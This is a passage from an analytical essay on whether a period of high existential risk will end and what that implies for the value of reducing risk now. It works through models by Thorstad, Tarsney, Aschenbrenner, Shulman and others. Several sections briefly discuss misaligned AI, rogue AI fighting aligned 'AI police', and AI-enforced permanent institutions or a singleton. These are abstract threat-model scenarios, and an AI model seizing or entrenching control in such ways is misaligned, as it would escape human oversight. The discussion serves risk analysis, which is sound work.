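The loss becomes serious when there are many such eras. Suppose a century with a risk of 20% is followed by quiet ones with a risk of 0.1%. Removing a tenth of the first century's risk is worth 20v, where v is the value of one century, if the danger never returns. If one more dangerous century comes after nine quiet ones, the action is worth about 16v. With ten dangerous centuries, each separated from the next by nine quiet ones, it is worth 3.3v. If the pattern repeats forever, it is worth just under v. One or two later dangers therefore leave most of the action's value in place, while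 an endless series reduces it almost to what it would be under permanent danger. Which case is more likely depends on whether new technologies will keep creating risks.

### Cumulative risk and the other dangers

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that advocates of reducing existential risk greatly overstate the value of doing so. The journal *Ethics* published the paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Two of the alleged mistakes concern how long risk stays low.

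The first mistake is to confuse cumulative risk with risk per century. Bostrom considers a future in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which comes to 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He infers that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, is worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad points out that the inference holds only if the 10^−8 is a reduction in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long, the average risk must be below about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad gives 1.6, which is slightly too low.) That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many advocates of reducing existential risk expect this century. Bostrom's reduction therefore requires a very large fall in risk, most of it in centuries that nobody alive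 today controls.

Thorstad is right that the two kinds of risk differ. If humanity has a 1 in 100 chance of surviving all the later centuries, taking 10^−8 off this century's risk saves an expected one million lives, not a hundred million. But the action does not have to cause the later fall in risk. Bostrom needs only a reasonable chance that risk will fall that far for other reasons. A brief action is then enough, as it was with the vaccine programme. The objection is strong against anyone who expects a 20% risk to continue, but much weaker against someone who expects a short period of danger. Thorstad mostly leaves the time of perils hypothesis aside in this paper.

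Thorstad also argues that keeping risk low once it has fallen is a problem of coordination between generations. If humanity is to average a risk of one in a million per century, a single century with a risk of one in ten adds as much risk as 100,000 centuries at that average. Each generation would have to restrain itself mainly for the benefit of people not yet born, and none could punish its successors for failing to do so. The problem is most serious if safety needs continual sacrifice. If an invention or institution made that sacrifice small, later generations would be less tempted to give up safety.

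The second alleged mistake is to ignore background risk, the dangers that an action leaves untouched. Thorstad's example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost of saving a year of life by preventing biological catastrophes. They suppose that $250 billion would remove 1% of the biological risk, and that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any one time for a million years. Thorstad recalculates the cost assuming that total risk stays at either 20% or 1% per century. He does this for a permanent reduction in biological risk and for one that lasts only this century.

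The figures below use one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates of biological risk, between 5 and 14 extinctions per 100,000 centuries. The last two rows apply the same method to a danger that ends.

| Total existential risk | How long biological risk is lower | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
| Not modelled: humanity lasts a million years | Throughout | $18 to $50 |
| 20% per century for ever | For ever | $7,100 to $20,000 |
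| 20% per century for ever | This century | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 1% per century for ever | For ever | $18 to $50 |
| 1% per century for ever | This century | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 20% per century for five centuries, then 0.01% | This century | $44 to $120 |
| 20% for one century, then 0.01% | This century | $18 to $50 |

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities. If risk stays at 20% per century, biosecurity is hundreds of times more expensive. Making the reduction in risk permanent would lower the cost only five-fold, so biosecurity would still be more expensive. If risk stays at 1% per century, a permanent reduction would lower the cost a hundred-fold, because humanity can expect to survive long enough to benefit.

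The last two rows show how much the cost depends on whether the danger is permanent. If the total risk is 20% this century and 0.01% per century from then on, a reduction that lasts only one century costs as little as Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated. If the danger lasts five centuries, the cost is about two and a half times as high, close to Thorstad's benchmark.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) similarly replies, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, that nobody can be nearly certain that the risk will stay high. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk, and only a 10% chance that it would survive other dangers until then. The value of preventing a catastrophe now would then fall by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if the future could contain 10^52 happy people.

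A factor of 100 matters little if the future could hold 10^52 people. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted only 10^16 years of life, and a hundred-fold increase would raise their cost estimate from $18–$50 to $1,800–$5,000, far above the benchmark. The reply therefore depends on a vast future as well as a chance of safety. The third mistake Thorstad alleges is taking such a future for granted. He cites projections by the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which low birth rates leave only 20 to 30 billion people still to be born, even if no catastrophe occurs. If birth rates stay that low, saving humanity is worth much less, however long the protection lasts.

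### Later events that cancel a difference made today

The philosopher Christian Tarsney considers lasting effects more generally in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), which examines the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on the far future. People who try to improve the far future usually try to put the world into a better state. They hope that it will stay there, and that without their action it would have stayed in the worse one. Tarsney calls the first condition persistence and the second complement persistence, and either can fail. Persistence is a property of the state, here the survival of civilisation, and doesn't measure how long the original action keeps lowering risk.

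It is easy to make a lasting change that doesn't matter. For example, someone could bury a corrosion-resistant object deep underground and be fairly confident that it would still be there in a million years. Tarsney thinks the difficulty is finding changes that are both important and lasting. He distinguishes two reasons for pessimism. Perhaps we can't make any such change, or perhaps we can make some but can't tell which. He finds the second much more plausible, because anyone who knew the true chances of every outcome could surely find a way to make one.

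Tarsney's main example compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on pandemics would slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. To estimate the increase, he supposes that humanity could raise this chance by one percentage point if it spent all its working time on doing so for a thousand years. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that time, so it raises the chance by p = 2 × 10^−14. He regards this figure as a very cautious lower bound.

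After those thousand years, what he calls an exogenous nullifying event can erase the difference. A negative one is a later catastrophe that would have destroyed civilisation anyway. A positive one creates a new intelligent civilisation, for example because another species evolves on Earth or settlers arrive from elsewhere. A positive event makes saving humanity matter less in the long run, much as a second campaigner reduces what the first one achieves.

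If nullifying events of either kind come at a constant yearly rate λ (Tarsney writes r), the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−λt). The value of the research is then

p × ∫ [v_e + v_s × n(t)] × e^(−λt) dt,

where v_e is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, v_s is its yearly value around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. The integral starts a thousand years from now and runs until the universe can no longer support life.

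If civilisation stays on Earth, the integral is close to v_e/λ. A difference made today lasts 1/λ years on average, so halving λ, the rate of nullifying events, doubles its value. If civilisation spreads at a constant speed, the number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time, and most of the value becomes proportional to 1/λ^4. Halving the rate then makes the research about 16 times as valuable. Tarsney's conclusion is therefore very sensitive to λ, which he considers the hardest figure to estimate.

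Thorstad reports that the research beats the health programmes in Tarsney's model when λ is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% per century. This assumes that people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light and that each star supports 300 million people. Thorstad objects that colonists would fill one planet before moving to the next. If each step of five light-years took them a thousand years, they would spread twenty times more slowly, and λ would have to fall to about 0.15% per century. With Tarsney's value of p and nobody living beyond Earth, the research would break even only if nullifying events happened less than about once in 80 million years. If p were a thousand times higher, that threshold would be about once in 80,000 years, so the result depends heavily on Tarsney's cautious value of p.

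Thorstad adds that many writers put existential risk above 1.3% per century. But their estimates are for this century, while Tarsney's rate applies only after the next thousand years. Tarsney chose a constant rate partly because he expects any time of perils to have largely ended by then. In the two-period model, λ corresponds to the later risk, r_l, plus the rate of positive events, while the present danger affects p. Even a severe danger would not raise λ if it lasted only five centuries, but one that lasted five thousand years would raise it for the first four thousand years that Tarsney's rate covers.

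Tarsney called longtermism "mostly robust" to this challenge in a talk on the paper. This conclusion depends partly on small probabilities that λ is extremely low and the future extremely large, and he accepts that some people will not want to base their choices on such probabilities.

### Choices that become permanent

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that extinction is not the only event whose effects could last. People often object to long-term plans because they expect the effects of any action to fade eventually, though many of them make an exception for extinction because nobody can undo it. Path-dependence means that where a process ends up depends on choices made along the way, and MacAskill thinks some of those choices may soon become extremely hard to reverse.

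Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper, lists several developments that could have this effect within our lifetimes. They include institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence, a worldwide concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings and the deliberate design of new kinds of beings. Some of these would remove ordinary causes of change. Governments lose power and rulers die, for instance, but an immortal ruler with incorruptible enforcers might keep the same laws indefinitely.

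If MacAskill is right, Muñoz Morán's limit of 50 years could be far too low for an action that shapes what becomes permanent. A ban on a catastrophic technology might normally last until the next change of government. If the ban were part of a lasting settlement, it could outlast the danger, and a long period of danger would then hardly reduce its value. The same mechanisms could also preserve a reckless policy, or an oppressive regime that amounts to an existential catastrophe.

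MacAskill says he is not very confident that such events will occur, but he thinks they are likely enough to make influencing them very valuable. Tarsney's epistemic worry applies here too, because to make a lasting improvement deliberately, people would have to predict which arrangements will become permanent, and they have no past AI-enforced constitutions or immortal rulers to learn from.

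## Whether the danger will end

Reducing risk this century can be worth thousands of centuries only if the danger ends and very little risk remains. A risk of 20% per century has to fall 200-fold to reach 0.1%, and 2,000-fold to reach 0.01%. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad points out that the usual reason for thinking the present risk is high makes such a fall hard to explain. People have become able to destroy themselves because technology has improved, and it will go on improving, which suggests the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain why people will learn to control dangerous technologies faster than they invent them. Some writers expect growing wisdom to achieve this, while others rely on greater wealth, settlements in space, or advanced AI and the institutions it could support.

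### Growing wisdom

If the danger comes from power outrunning wisdom, as Sagan thought, it ends when wisdom catches up. Thorstad quotes Bostrom's description of an optimist who expects humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices fade and people get used to thinking about global risks. Ord treats humanity as a single, very young agent that can acquire "civilisational virtues" such as prudence, patience, self-discipline, compassion and unity. A group can have traits that its members lack, so better institutions could make humanity more patient even if the average person stayed the same.

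Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why wisdom should grow quickly, or how far it would lower the risk. Greater unity, for example, might lower risk because a national government cares mainly about harm to its own citizens, while a united humanity would count harm to everyone. Thorstad says that many countries contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting them would make reducing risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge. Only India and China are that large, however. The United States has about 4%, so the factor is about 24 there and higher in smaller countries. A factor of twenty would bring a risk of 20% per century down to 1% if risk fell in proportion to the importance people gave to reducing it, but nobody has shown that it would fall that much.

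Some governments have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, and citizens' assemblies can represent people who are not yet born. Thorstad doubts that such reforms could persuade an impatient public to make great sacrifices for the distant future, and he expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

At first, though, people would need very little patience to see reducing the risk as worthwhile. A risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% a year, which in a population of 8 billion means about 18 million expected deaths annually. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes, so even people who care only about themselves and their children have a strong reason to reduce the danger. That reason weakens as the risk falls. At 0.1% per century, expected deaths are about 80,000 a year, or one-fifteenth of the number who die on the roads. Self-interest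 could therefore reduce the risk a great deal, but further reductions would depend largely on concern for later generations.

Thorstad allows that several virtues together might reduce the risk more than one would. Three independent changes that each cut the risk to a sixth would together cut it to 1/216. But the changes would probably overlap, because united, patient and prudent governments would adopt many of the same precautions. People who appeal to wisdom also don't say when it should arrive, so their argument gives more reason to hope for a short period of danger than to predict one.

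### Rising wealth

Wealth might lower the risk even if people grow no wiser. Some economists think that pollution follows an "environmental Kuznets curve", rising early in economic growth and falling once people are rich enough to care more about their surroundings than about extra goods. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argued that existential risk could follow a similar curve. The figures below come from that draft, but the following year's working paper, Aschenbrenner (2020), *Existential risk and growth*, has the same main findings.

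In the model, the yearly rate of existential catastrophe is

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β).

C is the world's total output of consumer goods, and H is its total output of safety, such as pollution control, nuclear treaties and laboratory protection. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, β measures how strongly safety lowers it, and the constant δ̄ sets the scale. Each kind of output depends on how many people work on it and on the available technology, which scientists improve.

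If society always devotes the same share of its workers and scientists to safety, consumption (C) and safety (H) eventually grow at the same rate, and the outcome depends on which exponent, ε or β, is larger. In a simulation, Aschenbrenner sets ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3. Doubling consumption then raises the risk by 32%, doubling safety lowers it by 19%, and doubling both raises it by 7%. If growth continued in this way, the risk would rise without limit and humanity would be certain to destroy itself.

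Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger than β. He infers this from the past century, when technological dangers grew along with the economy even though the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen. But he found no good data on safety spending, and the inference assumes that the formula is correct.

What can change the outcome is that richer people value safety more. An extra dollar adds less to a rich person's well-being than to a poor person's, while a rich person has at least as much to lose by dying. The parameter γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines. Most empirical studies put it above 1, which means that there is a limit to how much well-being consumption can buy. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is

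ũ = ū × c^(γ−1) + 1/(1 − γ),

where c is consumption per person and ū is a constant. Aschenbrenner uses γ = 1.5 and sets ũ at 4 today. For example, a person who consumes $20,000 a year would value a year of life at $80,000. If consumption per person quadruples to $80,000, the formula gives ũ = 10, so a year of life is now worth $800,000. People have become four times as rich but value an extra year of life ten times as highly.

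A society that makes the best use of its resources will therefore move people into safety work. If ℓ is the share of workers who produce consumer goods, the best division satisfies

(1 − ℓ)/ℓ = βδṽ/(1 − εδṽ),

where ṽ is the present value of continued survival, again measured in years of consumption. Aschenbrenner supposes that about 5% of workers are in safety today, which makes δṽ about 0.16. If this product doubles, the share rises to 10%. It reaches a third when the product is 1, and nearly everyone works on safety as it approaches 2.5. Nobody in the model has to care about distant generations. People discount future well-being by 2% a year just because it is later, and they still end up spending heavily on safety. This weakens Thorstad's objection about patience, at least for societies that keep getting richer.

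Moving people into safety is not always enough, because research has to improve safety faster than a growing economy adds danger. Let a be the long-run growth in output per person that results from each 1% of population growth, which supplies more scientists. (Aschenbrenner writes it as αλ/(1 − φ) and cites estimates between 0.5 and 2.) There are three main outcomes when ε is larger than β:

- If γ is above 1 and (ε − β)/β is below a, the risk eventually falls towards zero at a constant percentage rate. Humanity then has some chance of never destroying itself.
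- If γ is 1 or less and (ε − β)/β is below a, the risk settles at a constant level, and a catastrophe happens sooner or later.
- If (ε − β)/β is above a, the risk keeps growing even when almost everyone works on safety.

Aschenbrenner finds the last case "surprisingly possible". It occurs, for instance, when a is 0.5, ε is 0.75 and β is anything below 0.5.

Even in the favourable case, the risk falls slowly. With the simulation's values and population growth of 1% a year, Aschenbrenner's formulas imply that the risk eventually halves every 250 years if a is 2, every 620 years if a is 1, and every 2,500 years if a is 0.5. He writes that the curve takes hundreds or even thousands of years. In his simulation, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and still rising, and humanity has a 19.3% chance of surviving all the remaining danger, the same as its chance of surviving about 1,645 years at today's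 risk.

The model's result also depends on the population continuing to grow. If growth stops, safety technology eventually stops improving and the risk levels off. Some of the demographers Thorstad cites expect the world's population to shrink. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a commentary on the model, raises the question of how the results would change if productivity grew independently of population.

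Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments that the danger will end, but he doubts that consumption causes it. Pessimists worry most about engineered pandemics and misaligned AI (AI systems whose goals conflict with people's own), which depend more on what people know how to do than on how much they consume. In the EA Forum discussion of the draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter replies that ideas are harmless until somebody uses them. Understanding synthetic biology kills nobody, but many laboratories producing exotic organisms might. The commenter concedes that, once people know how to build a sufficiently dangerous AI, building one may be as bad as building a hundred.

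This disagreement affects how the risk could fall. In the model, moving workers from consumer goods to safety lowers the risk in two ways, by reducing C and by increasing H. If the knowledge itself is dangerous, only the second effect remains, because producing fewer goods does not undo a discovery. Safety research can also create dangers. Stopping a large asteroid would require better technology as well as labour, and technology that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also direct one towards it. Thorstad reports that Ord, among others, thinks developing it would be a bad idea.

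The model also assumes that humanity chooses how much to spend on safety as if it were one person. This is Shulman's main criticism in the *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* discussion. Safety is a global public good, which benefits everyone no matter who pays for it, so each country would prefer others to pay. Aschenbrenner agrees that real countries are unlikely to spend the optimal amount, but he uses that amount as a rough guide because institutions will probably aim for it over such long periods.

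The resulting delay could last centuries. Suppose a country with 5% of the world's people counts only the benefits to its own citizens. Before it values safety as highly as a united world would today, ũ must be roughly twenty times as high, which is the factor Thorstad allows for unity. On a rough estimate using Aschenbrenner's formula, its people would have to be about 190 times as rich, which would take some 525 years at 1% growth a year.

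*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* calls the model's conclusions "not very robust" and suggests that they should shift an undecided reader only a little. That seems fair, since the formula for risk is an assumption and nobody has measured its exponents. The mechanism behind the formula is more credible than the numbers. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) keep that mechanism as one of two ways technological development can lower risk, the other being the technical solutions it produces.

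### Settling other worlds

A catastrophe that killed everyone on Earth would not end humanity if people also lived elsewhere. For this reason, Carl Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation would have to become spacefaring, and Elon Musk wants to settle Mars partly for the same reason. Settlement would help less against disasters that can spread between worlds.

Suppose each inhabited world has a 20% chance per century of a catastrophe that kills everyone on it but spreads no further, and that people from surviving worlds always resettle the lost ones. Humanity then dies out only if every world is lost in the same century. The chance of that is 4% with two worlds, 0.16% with four, and one in 10 million with ten. But if dangers that strike all the worlds together add a 1% risk per century, the total risk cannot fall below 1% however many worlds people settle.

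Distance clearly protects against natural disasters, since asteroids or supervolcanoes are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. It may also protect against climate change. But Thorstad notes that Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand and the risk from climate change at one in a thousand. Eliminating both would remove less than a hundredth of Ord's total of one in six. Most of the rest comes from AI and engineered pandemics. Thorstad sees no reason why a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth could not deal with a few Martian colonists, or why people who had killed everyone on Earth with a pathogen could not carry it to other planets.

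In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), the political scientist Matthew Rendall defends settlement, arguing that distance would make wars between worlds difficult and probably pointless, as it once did between Europe and the Americas. Ord thinks that misaligned AI would probably threaten every settlement if it threatened one, because information can travel at the speed of light. Rendall replies that a message needs a recipient, and that some groups would leave Earth precisely to escape its society. They might cut off all communication and enforce the ban with their own AI systems. Others might give up modern technology. Only a minority of the settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

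Isolation gives less protection if an attacker can travel. One commenter on Rendall's post points out that sending a killer probe to a distant settlement would be far easier for an AI than sending the settlers had been for people. A present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and settlements on hostile planets would be more fragile than life on Earth. Rendall answers that few attackers would have a motive to hunt down isolated settlers at the edge of the solar system, and that defenders would see them coming. The commenter replies that the same argument applies on Earth. An AI that wants all available resources has a reason to attack a colony on Pluto, while one that doesn't may also leave isolated islanders on Earth alone.

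Settlements that gave up modern technology would be easy to attack, and it is hard to see how people could live on another planet without it. But even a temporarily independent settlement could save humanity by outlasting a nuclear winter or pandemic on Earth and then sending people back.

Settling space could also create new dangers. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, according to The Space Review's review of his book *Dark Skies*, puts space settlement in the same category as nuclear war and would avoid it altogether or delay it for several centuries. He compares the inhabited solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". Christopher Lankhof argues in *Security Among The Stars* that space settlement could significantly increase security if done well, and that people should shape it while it is still early.

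Another danger grows with the number of settlements. Any one of them might invent something that could destroy all the others, such as self-replicating machines or a way to make empty space collapse. If each settlement had a 0.01% chance per century of destroying the others this way, the total risk would be about 1% per century with a hundred settlements and almost 10% with a thousand. Nobody knows whether such inventions are possible, but if they are, spreading out further could eventually raise the risk again.

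The astronomer Ćirković argues that settlements around other stars would have years of warning before most attacks. Thorstad replies that people will not settle other stars for many millennia, which is far too late to help if the risk is as high as pessimists believe. If existential risk is 20% per century, humanity has about a 1 in 800 chance of lasting three thousand years, whereas at 1% the chance is 74%. Interstellar settlement could therefore plausibly make a fairly safe civilisation last, but it is very unlikely to save one that is in severe danger now. Settlements inside the solar system could come sooner, but they would protect much less against the dangers that pessimists fear most.

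### Advanced AI and lasting institutions

Shulman forecasts that the risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. His reasons, listed in the EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry, rely on several technologies together. He expects wealth and technology to protect people from all natural disasters, and cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation to protect them from biological threats. Neutral countries would be able to survive a nuclear winter. Local production would make economies easier to rebuild after a disruption, and space settlements would survive disasters on Earth. AI systems aligned with people's goals would stop those that aren't, and would help governments keep good policies in place. For example, they could enforce treaties against wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

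The first few changes make particular disasters survivable. AI and permanent policies would do more, because they could also deal with dangers nobody has foreseen. Shulman adds that the world will probably move from one unstable situation to another until it reaches a stable one.

Extinction is also a stable situation, however. Suppose that in every century humanity has a chance s of reaching lasting safety and a chance r of dying out, and otherwise remains in danger. Its chance of ever becoming safe is then s/(s + r). If s and r are both 20%, that chance is 50%, and the danger lasts two and a half centuries on average. If s is only 5%, the chance of ever becoming safe falls to 20%. Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach lasting safety, which in this model requires s to be greater than r.

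Shulman estimates that once humanity is safe, the remaining risk will be about one in a million per century, roughly how often he expects an encounter with an alien civilisation. His estimate excludes the possibility that our world is a computer simulation that someone could switch off. One reader doubted that friendly AI could stop every attack by misaligned AI, even 99.9% of the time, and thought this danger alone might be 1% to 5% per century.

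Shulman replied that a rogue AI is dangerous today because it would have much room to grow. The solar system could support trillions of AI systems for every person now alive. Once trustworthy systems had used most of that room, a new rogue AI would find few free resources and far more AI police than it could fight. He compared this to states' existing control over the use of force. States could also build and inspect the AI police together, so that no country had to trust another's.

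This reply explains how a safe order could defend itself against a single rogue system. It is less convincing against a fault that all the police systems share, because adding more of them would not help. The order would also have to last. A risk of one in a million per century means an even chance of surviving about 69 million years, and people have never tested an institution or machine for anything close to that long.

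Rendall makes a related case in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, where he treats the arrival of superintelligent AI mainly as a transition risk, which people face only once. Nuclear war, by contrast, is a state risk, because the danger accumulates for as long as countries keep the weapons. He adds that superintelligent AI may turn out to be impossible to build, in which case it will never kill us. If a benign superintelligence became what philosophers call a singleton, a single decision-maker with a permanent advantage over all competitors, it might remove the other existential risks too. Rendall thinks it reasonable to give a 5% or 10% chance to something making humanity's long-term survival secure, whether a singleton, space settlement or an unforeseen development. These figures are his own judgement and are much lower than Shulman's.

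Thorstad leaves the AI route out of *High risk, low reward*, explaining in a note that it raises too many conceptual and empirical questions to answer in the space available. His conclusion that the case for an end to the danger is inconclusive therefore covers wisdom, wealth and space settlement, but not AI, the route Shulman relies on most. Rendall says this omission puts "a big asterisk" on the argument.

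AI might not end the danger, because it is also one of the largest sources of it, and people would have to survive its arrival before it could protect them. A singleton powerful enough to prevent extinction could also make an oppressive regime permanent, so ending extinction risk is easier than ending existential risk as a whole.

### The case that new dangers will keep coming

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial inventions) or grey (inventions with mixed effects). A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, but they cannot know what is left in the urn or put a ball back.

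Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". There, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. Enough people also have motives to use destructive technology even if it harms everyone. For example, if anybody could build a nuclear weapon from household materials, and only one person in a million wanted to use one, that would still be about 8,000 people.

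Bostrom's hypothesis leaves open whether the danger will end. It implies that the danger lasts until people build much stronger institutions, which closely resemble the ones Shulman expects. Shulman's forecast and the hypothesis could both be true. Their implications for the later risk differ only if people don't build these institutions, or if the institutions fail to stop some inventions.

The urn also suggests measuring the danger per invention instead of per century. If each major invention has a probability q of causing a catastrophe, humanity's chance of surviving K more inventions is (1 − q)^K, however long they take. With ten inventions per century, a risk of 20% per century corresponds to a q of about 2.2%. If the number of inventions then doubles every century, the risk rises to 36% in the second century and 59% in the third. If people run out of dangerous things to discover, only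 the risk from existing technologies remains. Clusters of inventions separated by quiet periods would produce the repeated dangerous eras that Muñoz Morán modelled.

One participant in the *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* discussion used Ord's estimates to estimate how much of the present danger comes from future inventions. Removing the risks from misaligned AI and unforeseen technologies, and part of the risk from engineered pandemics, cut the human-made risk over the next hundred years from about 19% to between 0.3% and 4%. That would mean at least four-fifths of the danger comes from things people have not yet built. Another participant guessed that if today's risk never changed, it would amount to about 1% per century, mostly because of existing nuclear weapons and an unstable climate.

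These rough calculations show what ending the danger would require. Better control of today's weapons might remove most of the current risk, but it would leave most of the risk Ord expects this century. To reach a low r_l, people must either survive each new technology as it arrives or become able to handle the next one before it does.

History is little help in choosing between these views. Humanity has survived for about eighty years since the first atomic bomb. The chance of surviving that long would have been 84% if the risk were 20% per century and 99% if it were 1%, so the record is only weak evidence for the lower figure. It is not evidence that the risk is falling or rising, because eighty years could easily have passed without an existential catastrophe in either case.

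### The length of the danger and the risk afterwards

The table expresses each way the danger could end as a length for the high-risk period, N, and a later risk per century, r_l. The last column applies Thorstad's formula to an action that removes a tenth of this century's risk, assuming a risk of 20% per century until the danger ends. Where writers give no number, the table uses three centuries for "a few centuries" and thirty for "many millennia". For Aschenbrenner's model, N is the number of centuries at today's risk that would be as dangerous as the model's whole risk curve. The later risk in that model tends to zero, so the table uses one in a million.

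| Way out | N | r_l | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater unity cuts the risk twentyfold | 3 centuries | 1% | 1.3v |
| Rising wealth, as in Aschenbrenner's simulation | 16 centuries | 1 in a million | 700v |
| Settlements in the solar system, if a quarter of the risk affects all of them | 3 centuries | 5% | 0.3v |
| Settlements around other stars | 30 centuries | 0.01% | 0.4v |
| AI and lasting institutions, with Shulman's later risk | 3 centuries | 1 in a million | 12,800v |
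| AI and lasting institutions, if misaligned AI remains a threat | 3 centuries | 1% to 5% | 0.3v to 1.3v |
| None of them works | No end | 20% | 0.1v |

Shulman and the reader who doubted him expect the danger to subside equally soon, but their disagreement changes the value of the action by a factor of at least 10,000. Shortening Shulman's period of danger from three centuries to one would raise the value only from 12,800v to 20,000v. An estimate of how long the danger lasts (N) is therefore of little use without an estimate of the risk that remains afterward (r_l).

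The ways of ending the danger can also reinforce each other. For instance, AI might speed up economic growth, and richer countries might find it easier to agree on treaties. But r_l includes every danger that remains, so it can't be lower than the largest of them. If people ended all natural, nuclear and biological risk but still faced a 1% chance per century of losing control of AI, r_l would be 1%, and removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth 1.3v.

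## What uncertainty about the length does to the answer

Nobody knows how long the danger will last or how much risk will remain afterwards. Putting an average length into the formula for a danger of known length can give an answer that is far too low, because humanity's chance of getting through the danger falls exponentially as the danger gets longer.

### Why an average length misleads

Suppose existential risk is 20% per century during the danger and 0.1% per century afterwards, and the danger is equally likely to last two centuries or fifty. An action that removes a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16v if the danger lasts two centuries and 0.1v if it lasts fifty, so its expected value is about 8v. That is 46 times what the action would be worth if the danger were certain to last 26 centuries, the average of the two lengths, when its value would be about 0.18v.

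Humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two dangerous centuries and a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty. The average of these chances is 32%, far higher than the 1 in 330 chance of surviving 26 centuries, the average of the two lengths. Almost all of the 8v comes from the possibility that the danger lasts only two centuries. In this example, not knowing whether the danger will last two centuries or fifty is about as good as knowing that it will last five.

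Using the most likely length can mislead just as badly. If there is a 90% chance that the high risk lasts fifty centuries and a 10% chance that it lasts two, the action is worth 1.7v, but assuming fifty centuries gives a value of only 0.1v.

The same error can arise when there are more than two possible lengths. Suppose that after each century humanity survives, the danger has a 1 in 26 chance of ending. It would again last 26 centuries on average if humanity kept surviving, but the action is now worth 3.4v. If the chance of ending is only 1 in 260, the action is worth about 0.5v, compared with 0.1v if the danger were certain to last 260 centuries.

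When the risk is low, using the average length gives nearly the same answer as accounting for the uncertainty. Suppose the risk is 1% per century during the dangerous period, and the period is equally likely to last two or fifty centuries. The action is then worth 0.82v, compared with 0.80v if we assume the average of 26 centuries. Uncertainty about the length matters most to people who think the present risk is high.

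### Uncertainty about the later risk

The value of the safe era is roughly v divided by the later risk, r_l, so using the average of the possible values of r_l causes a similar error. Suppose the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% per century. The safe era is then worth either 99v or 9,999v, so its expected value is 5,049v. Using the average risk, 0.505%, gives only 197v. The action is therefore worth about 81v, rather than the 3.2v calculated from the average risk.

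A small chance that later risk is very low can add more to the expected value of the safe era than a large chance that it is moderate. If the later risk is probably 1% per century but has a 1% chance of being one in a million per century, the safe era's expected value is about 10,000v, compared with 99v if the risk were certain to be 1%.

The length of the danger and the later risk also need to be estimated together. Suppose the danger is equally likely to last two centuries or fifty centuries, and the later risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. If the short danger comes with the lower later risk, the action is worth 80v. If it comes with the higher one, the action is worth 0.9v. The first pairing seems more likely if one cause, such as strong and lasting institutions, would both end the danger early and keep risk low. But safety reached quickly might also be fragile, which would make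 the second pairing more likely.

### Weitzman's argument

The economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in interest rates. Economists discount future costs and benefits, counting a dollar in the future as worth less than a dollar today. At a constant rate, harms several centuries away count for almost nothing. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) asked what to do when nobody knows the right rate.

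Suppose the discount rate will be either 1% or 5% a year, with equal odds. A dollar paid in 200 years is worth 13.5 cents today at the lower rate and less than a hundredth of a cent at the higher one. The average of the two values is 6.8 cents, whereas discounting at the average rate of 3% would give a quarter of a cent. Weitzman argued that people should average the discount factors (here, the values in cents) and not the rates.

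In general, if the rate r_j has probability p_j, the average discount factor after t years is

A(t) = Σ p_j × e^(−r_j t).

The rate at which A(t) shrinks is a weighted average of the possible rates. Each rate's weight is proportional to p_j × e^(−r_j t), so the higher rates lose weight as time passes and the average approaches the lowest possible rate. Freeman, Groom and Pizer trace the case for declining discount rates to this argument, and report that Britain and France have adopted such rates.

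Weitzman assumed that a project is worthwhile if its expected value today is positive, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of the essay *The discount rate is not zero*. In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier measured values at the future date instead and got the opposite result, that the highest rate dominates in the long run. In the example above, a project that costs a dollar today must return about $15 in 200 years by Weitzman's test and about $11,000 by Gollier's. According to the passage, most economists in the debate now accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though they disagree about why.

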